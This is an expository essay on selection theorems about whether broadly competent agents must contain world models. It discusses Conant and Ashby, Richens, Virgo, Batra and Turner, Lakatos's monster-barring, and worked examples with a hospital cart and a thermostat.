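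*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a related effect in tiny networks trained to compute simple logical functions such as AND and OR. Researchers can often explain one of these networks in several incompatible ways that all fit its behaviour and activations. The number of valid explanations fell as the network learned more functions at once, up to four functions, and showed no clear change beyond that. So a probe of a single-task network may find just one of many equally good accounts of what the network computes.

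Theory also suggests that the choice of tasks matters more than their number. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) considers networks that favour simple solutions. If the training tasks are a uniform random sample of all possible tasks, the true description of the world is no simpler on average than any scrambled version of it, so the networks' bias toward simplicity does not lead them to the true one. Weighting the sample slightly toward simple tasks is enough to make the true description simpler on average, so that the bias favours it.

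The largest relevant case among controllers is TD-MPC2, a program that moves simulated bodies by planning with a learned model. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) examines a version with 317 million parameters, trained on 30 tasks at once. In several tasks, including most of the walking-figure tasks, the program earned nearly the maximum reward even though its model scored close to zero for accuracy over sequences of time steps. The model stayed accurate for simple systems such as a pendulum but became inaccurate within a few time steps for walking and hopping bodies.

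The thirty tasks are less broad than they sound, because they involve 11 different bodies, or fewer than three tasks per body on average. The program also receives a code for the task, so it can learn each one more or less separately. Its success is a reason not to assume that a long list of tasks will produce an accurate model. It isn't a counterexample to the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which requires competence at goals that test each transition.

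None of these studies trains controllers to equal skill on narrower and broader sets of tasks in the same world and then compares the information they contain about its transitions. Letcher and colleagues varied the number of goals for their agents in FourRooms, but they recovered the transitions from stored values, which a competent agent doesn't need to have.

Such an experiment would also have to separate the effects of breadth and practice, because if two agents train for the same time, the one with more tasks gets less practice at each. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) addresses this problem in networks that learn arithmetic. Its main comparison uses up to 16 tasks, and it trains an extra 16-task network for twice as long, so that this network gets as much practice at each task as the one with eight. An experiment on controllers would need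 the same precaution, and it would have to choose tasks according to which worlds they distinguish.

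## Does setting narrow agents aside save the theorems?

Nobody has found a world model in a thermostat, and the model in the game-playing program MuZero is unreliable for actions MuZero wouldn't take. Defenders of the selection theorems reply that such agents are too narrow to be counterexamples. This reply is logically valid, but it protects fewer claims than people may suppose, and it can be used carelessly to explain away any evidence.

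### What the argument protects

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is competent at a wide enough set of goals, its policy determines an approximation of the transition function. A counterexample would be a cart that succeeds at the diagnostic goals for every room while its choices reveal nothing about its wheels. A thermostat can't be given those goals, so nothing discovered about its wiring could count for or against the theorem. Even if an engineer found a detailed simulation of the room inside a thermostat, that wouldn't confirm the theorem.

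Conant and Ashby's title refers to every good regulator, so the thermostat remains a counterexample to the popular reading of it. Adding a breadth condition would change the claim without repairing the 1970 proof. The proof works by moving probability from rarer outcomes to more common ones, and that step is the same however many tasks the regulator has.

The newer theorems don't depend on the old one, so they hold even though it fails, but they can't be used to repair it. According to Virgo and colleagues, Conant and Ashby concluded that it is pointless to design a regulator without first building a model. Someone designing a thermostat can ignore that advice, and nothing proved since 1970 gives them a reason to follow it.

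### Is breadth the only thing that requires a model?

The recovery theorems prove only that broad competence requires a model. Some people respond to the thermostat example by saying that narrow agents don't need models, but that doesn't follow from the theorems.

Richens and colleagues faced this gap in their own work. Their error bound is trivial for goals with a depth of one, which could have meant either that myopic agents don't need a world model or that the theorem fails to capture what they need. They settled the question with a separate proof about myopic agents.

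That proof doesn't cover an agent with a single long-term goal, which is narrow in a different way. The n log m ceiling found by Harwood and colleagues applies to some of these agents, but not to those with memory in worlds with hidden states. If "narrow" means "having one goal", some narrow agents do need models. For example, a robot whose one goal is to obey a daily card needs to know whatever the cards test.

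An agent may have a world model even where no theorem requires one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can underestimate what an agent knows. An agent might learn an accurate model but plan so badly with it that it fails the competence condition. The theorem wouldn't apply to that agent, but a probe of its activations might still find the model.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a broadly competent agent knows everything. Suppose that one time in a thousand, driving right from room 3 makes the cart slide two rooms instead of one. For a cart with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 101, the error bound for this transition is 0.0047, nearly five times the transition's probability, so the recovered model could leave the slide out. The bound would guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true value only if the cart were competent at goals about 222,000 steps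 deep. An agent whose model omits a rare event is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem, even if its abilities are very broad.

### A theorem about every regulator

Virgo and colleagues instead drop the breadth premise. They prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to sensory input.

Suppose a thermostat in a hospital ward has two internal states, On and Off. Each minute, the ward warms by one degree if the thermostat is On and cools by one degree if it is Off. The sensor then reads "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "hot" at 21 or above, and "fine" in between. A cold reading switches the thermostat On, a hot one switches it Off, and a fine one leaves it unchanged.

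The good set contains the combinations of controller state and environment state that count as success. If the staff want the ward between 19 and 21 degrees, the good set has six members, one for each pairing of On or Off with 19, 20 or 21. The system can start in the good set and then leave it, since a thermostat that is On at 21 degrees will heat the ward to 22.

A regulating set is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is inside. This thermostat has a regulating set of four states. The system moves from On at 19 degrees to On at 20, then Off at 21, then Off at 20, and back to On at 19. Virgo and colleagues call a controller a good regulator if it has at least one regulating set.

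The belief map assigns to each controller state all the environment states paired with it in the regulating set. On is paired with 19 and 20, so an observer can interpret a thermostat that is On as believing that the ward is at 19 or 20 degrees, and one that is Off as believing that it is at 20 or 21.

These beliefs have to change as a sensible person's would. Such a person would work out what their action does to each possibility they currently allow, then discard any result that conflicts with the new sensor reading. The next belief must include every result that remains. It may include more, because Virgo and colleagues let the imagined person forget things. When the thermostat is On, its belief is "19 or 20 degrees", and the heater raises those temperatures to 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads "fine", only 20 remains. The thermostat stays On, so its belief includes 20 but also 19, which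 it could have ruled out. If the sensor reads "hot", only 21 remains, and the thermostat switches to Off, whose belief includes 21.

The proof is short because each property of a regulating set is also a property of the beliefs.

| Regulating set | Beliefs |
|---|---|
| The system never leaves it | Every update is consistent |
| It has at least one member | In some state, the controller considers at least one situation possible |
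| It lies inside the good set | In every state, the controller believes that its goal is met |

Only the first row needs an argument. By definition, a pair of controller state x and environment state y is in the regulating set exactly when a controller in state x considers y possible. So the system never leaves the set exactly when, whenever the controller considers y possible and y would turn into y′, the controller considers y′ possible in its next state. This is the condition for a consistent update. The three equivalences together imply that a controller is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as updating its beliefs consistently and always believing it is succeeding.

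The proof doesn't assume that the controller performs optimally, handles a range of tasks or observes the whole environment. It does assume that nothing happens by chance, and Virgo and colleagues say that the extension to random systems isn't obvious. Their standard of success is also low, since the controller only has to succeed from one favourable starting point. For example, a device that does nothing counts as a good regulator of a pencil balanced on its tip if the pencil starts perfectly upright and nothing disturbs it.

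### The doorstop and the detective

In the proof, the observer uses the ward's rate of warming to judge whether the thermostat's beliefs change correctly. If we move the same thermostat to a ward that warms and cools by half a degree a minute, it also keeps that ward between 19 and 21 degrees, and an observer can interpret it as having an accurate model of the slower ward. Since the thermostat is the same in both wards, neither rate can be stored inside it.

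Virgo and colleagues accept this. In their view, a model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, because the observer decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which regulating set to use. Richens and colleagues assume much less about the observer, who can start with no knowledge of the transition probabilities and learn them from the agent's choices.

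Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has no sensors and only one internal state, and holds the door open just by being there. The theorem applies to it, so an observer can interpret it as believing that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. The model behind this belief could include the complete physics of the door, but the belief never changes and isn't connected to anything that varies inside the doorstop. They call such a model trivial and doubt that the interpretation is worth taking seriously.

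Virgo and colleagues contrast this case with a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. The detective's belief map reflects something real, because which suspects remain possible depends on the detective's state of mind, which depends on what the witnesses said. They attribute the difference to how "intertwined" the detective is with the environment, and they place many simple robots and simulated creatures between the two extremes. They don't offer a measure of intertwinement, so we can't tell from the theorem alone which controllers are like the detective. They also decline to conclude, as Conant and Ashby did, that designers should always begin with a model.

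A theorem's conclusion has to be true of every controller it covers, so a theorem that covers the doorstop can't guarantee more than a doorstop contains. A stronger conclusion requires a condition that excludes the doorstop.

| Result | Controllers covered | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Virgo and colleagues | every good regulator in a world without chance | an interpretation in terms of beliefs, possibly trivial |
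| Harwood and colleagues | those optimal for one reward | n log m bits about which actions are best |
| Khetarpal and colleagues | those competent at many tasks in one part of the world | approximate transition probabilities for that part |
| Richens and colleagues | those competent at all goals up to a given depth | an approximation of the whole transition function |

### Barring monsters

Excluding awkward cases can look like cheating. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied when it is legitimate in mathematics, in a series of articles that take the form of a classroom dialogue. The class in Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, is discussing Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces:

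V − E + F = 2

V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so the formula works. A student describes a cube with a cubical hollow inside it, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12, or 4. Another student, Delta, protests that this is a monster, not a polyhedron, and redefines the word to exclude it. Delta answers each new counterexample with a new definition, until an exasperated classmate suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula. The teacher calls Delta's method monster-barring and rejects it as always ad hoc, because it can dispose of any counterexample.

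People could defend the good regulator theorem in the same way, by insisting that a thermostat isn't really a regulator or that a cart without a model isn't really competent.

In *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, the class considers better methods. One student retreats to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. This may be safe, but he chooses the restriction without consulting the proof, and it excludes many solids that obey the formula. The teacher instead looks for the step where the proof fails. The proof begins by removing one face of the solid and stretching the rest flat on the blackboard, as if it were made of rubber. A solid shaped like a picture frame, for which V − E + F is 0, can't be flattened this way. The teacher therefore turns the hidden assumption into a condition and restricts the formula to solids that can be. Lakatos calls this lemma-incorporation, a lemma being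 a step on which a proof relies.

*Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics* (Currie, 1979) retells one of Lakatos's examples from the history of analysis. Augustin-Louis Cauchy had "proved" that whenever a sequence of continuous functions converges, its limit is also continuous. When counterexamples appeared, Niels Henrik Abel restricted the theorem to a safe class of functions, power series. Philipp Seidel went back to Cauchy's proof and found that it needed the sequence to converge uniformly, which roughly means at a similar pace everywhere. Seidel's condition excluded the counterexamples without excluding many functions for which the theorem was true.

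One of Lakatos's students points out that not every condition will do. Requiring polyhedra to have at least 17 edges would exclude a troublesome cylinder, but also the cube. To guard against this, the condition must come from the proof.

The breadth premise passes this test for the newer theorems. If the cart isn't competent at one of Richens and colleagues' diagnostic goals, the observer learns nothing from its choice, and the proof fails at that step. But if we add the breadth premise to Conant and Ashby's proof, the proof uses it no more than it uses the 17 edges.

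Richens and colleagues also included the premise in their theorem from the start, so they can't have added it to dispose of a counterexample. Their stated condition, competence at every goal up to some depth, is more like convexity, a safe choice that is stronger than the proof needs. Cifuentes has since relaxed the condition. *Proofs and Refutations (II)* describes this as a sound approach, in which one proves the theorem for a safe domain and then checks which conditions the proof used.

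The slogan that every good regulator needs a model can still lead to monster-barring. Delta could keep the words "all polyhedra" only by changing what "polyhedra" meant. Someone who repeats the slogan and, when shown a thermostat, explains that they were thinking of general agents is likewise changing what "regulator" means.

Currie raises a further worry. Once a condition is part of a theorem, the old counterexample satisfies the theorem trivially, and he asks whether that should content us. It may be better to look for a more general relationship that covers the awkward cases too. For polyhedra there is one. If a solid is in one piece, has no internal hollows and has faces without holes in them, then

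V − E + F = 2 − 2h

where h is the number of tunnels through it. The cube has none and the picture frame has one, so the frame is now an ordinary instance of the rule. The equivalent for controllers would be a formula that takes the breadth of an agent's tasks and gives the least it must know. The thermostat would then be a case at the low end rather than an exclusion. Harwood and colleagues have supplied something close to that end of the formula, but nobody has the whole of it.

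### Fixing breadth before looking for the model

Even a legitimate condition can be misused. A theorem can establish that broad competence requires a model, but not whether a particular agent's tasks are broad. For example, the program TD-MPC2 learned 30 simulated movement tasks while its model remained inaccurate for walking bodies. A defender might say that the tasks weren't broad enough. If the only evidence for this is the inaccurate model, then, like the exasperated classmate defining a polyhedron, the defender has defined "broad" to mean "produces an accurate model".

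To rule this out, someone has to score the breadth of the tasks, as in the four-cell corridor example, and commit to the score before anyone examines the agent. If the agent then performed well on tasks that separate two worlds, but its policy and memory showed no trace of the difference, they couldn't reply that the tasks were too narrow.

It also helps if the tasks come from people with no stake in the answer. Harwood and colleagues find the goals of the 2025 theorem unnatural, partly because stating them requires linear temporal logic, a formal notation for what must happen and in what order. Richens and colleagues regard the notation as standard for giving instructions to agents. They note that several groups have built agents that can follow new instructions written in it without further training, and they suggest trying their recovery procedure on those agents. This would be a fairer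 test than one with goals designed for extracting world models, because the builders were trying to make agents that follow instructions.

Lakatos later proposed a similar standard for science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that, in his view, scientists may protect a central idea from refutation by changing the assumptions around it, but each new version should predict something unexpected, and some of those predictions should come true. If they never do, the research is degenerating. The claim that task breadth explains what trained agents know needs to meet this standard, though a mathematical theorem doesn't.

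As a small test in the same corridor, suppose researchers train three carts in all four possible worlds (good grip, poor grip, a wet patch and reversed controls) and let each drive around before its first order to find out which world it is in. The first cart receives only orders to reach cell 4. The second receives orders for cell 4 and cell 1. The third receives orders for cell 4 and, just as often, urgent orders, for which it can call a porter instead of driving. The best actions, worked out in advance, determine which differences between the worlds each cart has to remember.

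| Orders | Good or poor grip | Poor grip or wet patch | Normal or reversed controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 | no | no | yes |
| Cell 4 and cell 1 | no | no | yes |
| Cell 4 and urgent | yes | no | yes |

The carts would need to be equally good at reaching cell 4, or a difference in knowledge might only reflect a difference in skill. They should also learn which action to take without estimating how long each trip will last, because grip affects those estimates whatever the orders are.

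Each "yes" entry follows from the mathematics if the cart performs well enough. If a cart played almost perfectly but its memory didn't register reversed controls, some assumption would have to be false, perhaps because the cart could still see the evidence when it acted. Each "no" entry means only that the tasks don't require the cart to remember the difference, in line with Nayebi's point that necessity is relative to the task. To predict that the cart will forget it, we must also assume that training preserves little that the tasks don't use.

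That assumption could easily be wrong. If the cart with orders for cells 1 and 4 remembered the grip as well as the cart with urgent orders did, every theorem would still be true, but breadth would poorly explain what agents learn. Existing evidence doesn't settle this. Park found that networks trained on more kinds of question represented the world more similarly, but two networks can have similar representations that both contain little information about the world.

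A related prediction is that a competent agent's mistakes about the world will be concentrated where its tasks rarely or never test it. MuZero fits this pattern, since its model is least accurate for actions it seldom takes. But researchers had already reported that in 2023, so it hardly counts as a successful prediction. A stronger test would be to choose a transition that an agent's tasks ignore, add a task that depends on it, and see whether the agent's knowledge of that transition improves more than its knowledge of other transitions.

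The recovery theorem also suggests that, among instruction-following agents with no built-in model, those that can handle longer sequences of instructions should yield more accurate recovered models. If the error falls as one over the square root of goal depth, as it did in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, agents that can handle sequences four times as long should yield models with about half the error. But every agent in that experiment planned with a model from the start, so the result might not carry over to agents that learned without one.

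## Do the theorems say anything once broad competence is assumed?

Scoring an agent's breadth in advance stops people from explaining away every failure. But a critic can object, more basically, that we hardly seem to need a theorem to show that an agent must have information about how the world works if it is good at enough tasks that depend on this.

### Goals that ask for the answer

The diagnostic goals make the cart bet on how often its wheels will grip. Harwood and colleagues describe competence at these goals as equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. Cifuentes points out that the goals don't require the cart to move intelligently, so it could pass every test and still be very bad at delivering medicine on time. On this view, the theorem already assumes its conclusion that the cart knows the probabilities.

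The objection that the theorems say little once broad competence is assumed is partly right, but that premise is only about the agent's choices, and each choice reveals only whether a probability is above or below some threshold. The theorem establishes how many choices an observer needs, how deep the goals must be, and how the error grows as the agent fails more often. Without a proof, it would be hard to guess that an observer can approximately recover every transition probability even from an agent that usually fails.

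The answers to 750 questions about the corridor contain roughly the whole transition function, and anyone with that function and enough computing power can plan for any goal in the corridor, including prompt deliveries. So a cart that is competent at a few hundred diagnostic goals has most of the information it would need for ordinary ones, even if it can't use that information.

Circularity is a bigger problem when someone wants to apply the theorem. Richens and colleagues hope people can extract world models from highly capable agents in environments people don't understand, and use the models to check whether plans are safe. But the observer first has to establish that the agent is competent at the diagnostic goals. She could let the cart attempt one of them 20 times and count its successes. Each attempt includes ten tries at driving right from room 3, so she would see 200 tries. She could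 estimate the probability directly from those, with a typical error of about 0.03, and would learn no more from the cart's choices.

The theorem helps her only if she has another reason to trust the agent on transitions she hasn't watched. The obvious reason would be that it does well at ordinary jobs.

### Would ordinary goals do?

Before Wentworth published his repair of the good regulator theorem, the AI researcher Alex Turner told him in a forum discussion that he already had a similar result. Turner's result was that one can compute all of an environment's optimal value functions if and only if one knows its dynamics up to isomorphism, that is, apart from the labels. An optimal value function gives the most reward an agent can expect from each state. The rewards here are ordinary ones, given for being in some states rather than others.

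Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that the values determine the dynamics in environments without chance. One value function per state is enough, each for a reward that only that state gives. Suppose the corridor's floor is dry, so moves never fail, and each step of delay makes a reward worth 10 percent less. If only room 5 gives a reward, room 4 is worth 0.9 times as much as room 5, and room 3 is worth 0.81 times as much. Any room worth exactly 0.9 times as much as the target must be one move away from it. Repeating this for all five rooms shows which moves are possible, but not which command produces each one.

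However, this result is about values, and competence requires only the right actions. Suppose a cart in the ward has one button that keeps it there and one that takes it to the pharmacy. In the pharmacy both buttons do the same thing, but an observer doesn't know whether they keep the cart there or send it back to the ward. The best actions are the same in both cases, whatever the rewards in the two rooms, but the values can differ. If the pharmacy gives a reward of 1 per step, being there is worth 10 to a cart that can stay and about 5.3 to one that has to leave. An observer could tell the two cases apart from the cart's values, if it has any, but never from its choices. Turner's result therefore leaves open how much of the dynamics an agent's policy must contain.

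*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) answers this question for agents that choose perfectly under every reward of a given kind. The table shows, for each of four possible worlds, the probability that each button puts the cart in the pharmacy at the next step.

| Room and button | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ward, B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
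| Pharmacy, A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Pharmacy, B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Worlds 1 and 2 are Batra's example. In both, B is the better button for reaching the pharmacy from either room, so the cart should press B whenever the pharmacy's reward is higher than the ward's and A whenever it is lower. An observer who knew the cart's best actions for every pair of rewards still couldn't tell the two worlds apart.

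Rewards can also depend on the button. If B drains the battery, the hospital might subtract a penalty from the cart's reward for pressing it. In the ward, B raises the chance of reaching the pharmacy by 0.4 in World 1 and by only 0.1 in World 2, so with some penalties B is worth pressing only in World 1. But these rewards can't distinguish Worlds 3 and 4, which follow from Batra's formula when each step of delay makes a reward worth 20 percent less. B raises the chance by 0.45 in World 3 and by 0.5 in World 4. But being in the pharmacy rather than the ward is worth a tenth less in World 4, because the advantage doesn't last as long. The two effects cancel exactly, so the largest penalty at which B is worth pressing is the same in both worlds.

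Batra proves that if every transition is possible, the worlds that rewards on states and actions can't distinguish from the real one form a family with n(n − 1) dimensions, where n is the number of states. The family of all possible worlds has m times as many dimensions, where m is the number of actions. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, the best actions for every such reward therefore leave 380 of the 1,900 dimensions undetermined. But those best actions do determine exactly how much better any action is than any other, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards.

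The rest can be recovered when the reward can depend on where an action leads, for instance if the hospital rewards the cart only when pressing B in the ward takes it to the pharmacy. The best actions for all such rewards determine every transition from every state where the agent has a choice. In the proof, Batra constructs a reward that is a fair bet in one world and a favourable one in the other, and lets the agent decline it. These bets are on individual transitions, much like the diagnostic goals.

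The critic is right that recovering the whole transition function from choices requires goals that assign values to transitions. But choices under ordinary goals about places and costs are enough to recover a large part of it, and those goals are not disguised questions about transitions. Batra assumes perfect choices for infinitely many rewards, however, and leaves open what a finite set of tasks or an imperfect agent would reveal.

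Agents that store values seem to contain more than this minimum. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Agents trained to reach positions and agents trained to reach velocities contained nearly identical models. The researchers also found a rank correlation of 0.98 between an agent's performance and the accuracy of its model.

### Does any agent meet the condition?

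Another complaint is that the theorem describes agents that don't exist. Every agent in the experiment by Richens and colleagues failed completely on some goals, and Lu and colleagues proved that imperfect agents of a common type must eventually fail that badly if the goals are deep enough. If no real agent satisfies the premise, the theorem is only vacuously true of real agents and implies nothing about them.

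The theorems about average regret and partial models avoid some of the complaint about assuming broad competence because they require weaker conditions. Whether the complaint still applies is an empirical question, since we can measure whether an agent meets those conditions.

An observer has to measure the agent's competence. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent fails badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as competent. An observer who wrongly assumes competence could therefore recover a wrong model, and she couldn't detect the error from the agent's choices.

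In 2026, most agents that people call general-purpose are language models that take actions. Some evidence suggests that language models can learn to predict the results of actions. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models trained to predict the next state of text-based environments kept track of the situation over long stretches and helped other agents to learn. The benefits depended on the environment's complexity and on how much of its behaviour the training data covered. But these models learned to predict because researchers trained them to, so their success doesn't show that competent action requires prediction.

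Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, come closer to the question. They placed language-model agents in grid worlds described in text, estimated the agents' beliefs from their reports and internal activations, and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the value the agents placed on each action. The agents' information about the state and about values was often more reliable than their behaviour suggested. A model recovered from such an agent's choices would probably understate what the agent had represented. The result also suggests that low regret is hard to achieve because an agent can have the information it needs and fail to act on it.

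None of these studies measures a general-purpose agent's regret on the diagnostic goals or recovers a transition function from its choices. The recoveries described so far come from small simulated worlds, and both Lu and colleagues and Richens and colleagues built a model into their agents. Researchers could run an inexpensive first test on a language model by giving it a log of several thousand drives along the corridor, asking it the 750 questions, and comparing the recovered probabilities with the frequencies in the log.

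Good performance at long practical tasks can't replace a test like this. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again, whereas the diagnostic goals require it to commit before its first try. Most practical settings also violate the theorem's other assumptions. An office has no short list of states, and the people in it keep changing how it works. So nobody yet knows whether general-purpose agents satisfy even the weaker conditions.

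### A table that passes every test

If an agent satisfies the theorems' assumptions, its policy contains a world model, but a giant lookup table could implement that policy without making any predictions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

The corridor has 15 combinations of room and action, which form 32,768 possible sets. Each set can be a target for now, for the next step or for some later time, so there are 98,304 of the simplest goals. Putting two of these in order gives about 9.7 billion sequences, and a composite goal can accept any selection of them. The number of composite goals of depth two therefore has nearly three billion digits. Many of these goals are equivalent, but a table with a separate row for each could never exist. The corridor's transition function, by contrast, consists of 75 numbers.

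A cart that handled all those goals would have to work out its actions from something much smaller than the table. A planning program together with the 75 numbers would be enough, so the shortest program that does the job can't be much longer than that. But training needn't find the shortest program, and the shortest one might store its information in a form that nobody would recognise as transition probabilities. Wentworth and Nayebi both had to assume that an agent remembers no more than it needs before they could say what its memory looks like. Planning from a compact model also takes time at every decision, so an agent that must respond quickly may do better to store ready-made answers for its most common goals.

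This reply is also in tension with the reply to the circularity charge, which relied on a short list of goals being enough. A table with 750 entries would take very little memory to store. The fewer goals the premise requires, the weaker the case that the agent must contain anything more structured than a table.

A table of 750 entries is closer to a model than it sounds, because its entries for the wet patch switch from one opening to the other at a threshold that crudely records how often the wheels grip there. But the table has no way to use that record to plan a delivery.

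Researchers can test whether an agent uses its information by altering its activations, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban player, but Richens and colleagues warn that this method risks being circular too. They argue that anyone who expects an agent to adapt sensibly when its beliefs change already assumes that it copes with interventions, and by the theorem about shifts, such an agent has a causal model. That seems too harsh, because the test can fail. Okcu and colleagues found that editing activations gave them only limited control over an agent's actions. When they instead gave it the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision, its action followed that reasoning.

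Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still surprisingly ambiguous, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. If an implicit model counts, the theorem shows that broadly competent agents have world models. But readers may easily take it to mean that such agents need a separate part that makes predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, observes that research on language agents has focused almost entirely on policies, and sets out to train a language model that simulates environments.

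Such a simulator may well be useful, but the theorem isn't a reason to build one, since a separate simulator is optional if every broadly competent agent's policy already contains the information. Richens and colleagues argue that their result removes a key motivation for model-free training, which was to avoid the difficulty of learning a model. They are right that the difficulty is unavoidable, but we need experiments to find out whether an explicit model makes it easier to overcome.

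### Where nobody can learn the dynamics

The theorem's most useful consequence is its contrapositive. If a policy can't contain an accurate model of an environment because nobody has the information, the agent can't have a low failure rate on all deep goals in that environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with bounded regret are effectively limited to "solvable" domains, where learning the dynamics and planning with them is feasible.

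Suppose the hospital lays a new floor in the corridor, and nothing in the cart's training shows whether the wheels will grip 40 percent of the time or 60 percent. The cart gets 51 tries and a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can wait first and then succeed at most 25 times, or drive left first and then succeed more than 25 times. On either floor, the right opening works about 93 percent of the time and the wrong one about 7 percent. Since the cart can't tell the floors apart, it must choose its opening in the same way on both, even if it randomises. Whatever its training method, design or computing power, its chance of success on at least one floor is therefore at most 50 percent, which is a failure rate of at least 0.46 relative to the 93 percent it could have achieved.

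More generally, the error bound implies that if the true probability is 0.5 and the estimate recovered from an agent's choices is off by more than 0.1, the agent has less than half the best possible chance of success at some goal of depth 101 or less. At some goal of depth 1,001 or less, it has less than a twentieth of the best possible chance.

The same reasoning applies to the amount of data an agent needs. Estimating a probability near one half with a typical error of 0.01 takes about 2,500 observations. A model-free learner needs about as much data to perform as well on the diagnostic goals as an agent with that estimate, unless a designer supplies the information in some other way. But it can save data by skipping the model if its task doesn't depend on that probability.

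Agents in unpredictable domains may still succeed at some tasks. The cart might choose the right opening by luck, or the hospital might never set a goal that depends on the floor. The cart could also practise, and after 51 trial drives it could tell which floor it was on about 93 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will have to learn on the job where they can't learn the dynamics in advance, at a pace limited by how fast they can interact with the world. The restriction matters most when agents have no chance to practise. Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death might have put animals in that position.

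The premises of every valid deduction already contain its conclusion, so that is no objection to this result. Richens and colleagues call their proof a reduction, a common kind of argument in computer science. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose another program could tell whether any two programs always behave alike. We could take any program, alter it so that it prints "done" if it stops and otherwise prints nothing, and check whether it behaves like a program that runs forever without printing anything. This would tell us whether the original program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible in general, so the comparison program can't exist and people don't need to look for one. Such a program would contain a solution to Turing's problem, much as a competent policy contains a model.

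Nayebi compares the bets in his proofs to proper scoring rules, which are payments that a forecaster maximises, on average, by stating the probability they actually believe. The squared penalty that made the cart report its exact belief about the lift is one such rule. Proving that it works takes a line or two of algebra, and the result is useful because it lets people get honest probabilities from forecasters they don't trust. The recovery theorem does something similar with choices. By contrast, Richens and colleagues point out that one can use a representation theorem like Savage's to attribute beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts purely at random.

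The comparison with Turing is limited because he proved that his problem is unsolvable, whereas the recovery theorem doesn't show that any particular environment's dynamics are impossible to learn. Whether they can be learned depends on the data available, how quickly conditions change and how much practice the agent can get, so it must be established separately for each environment.
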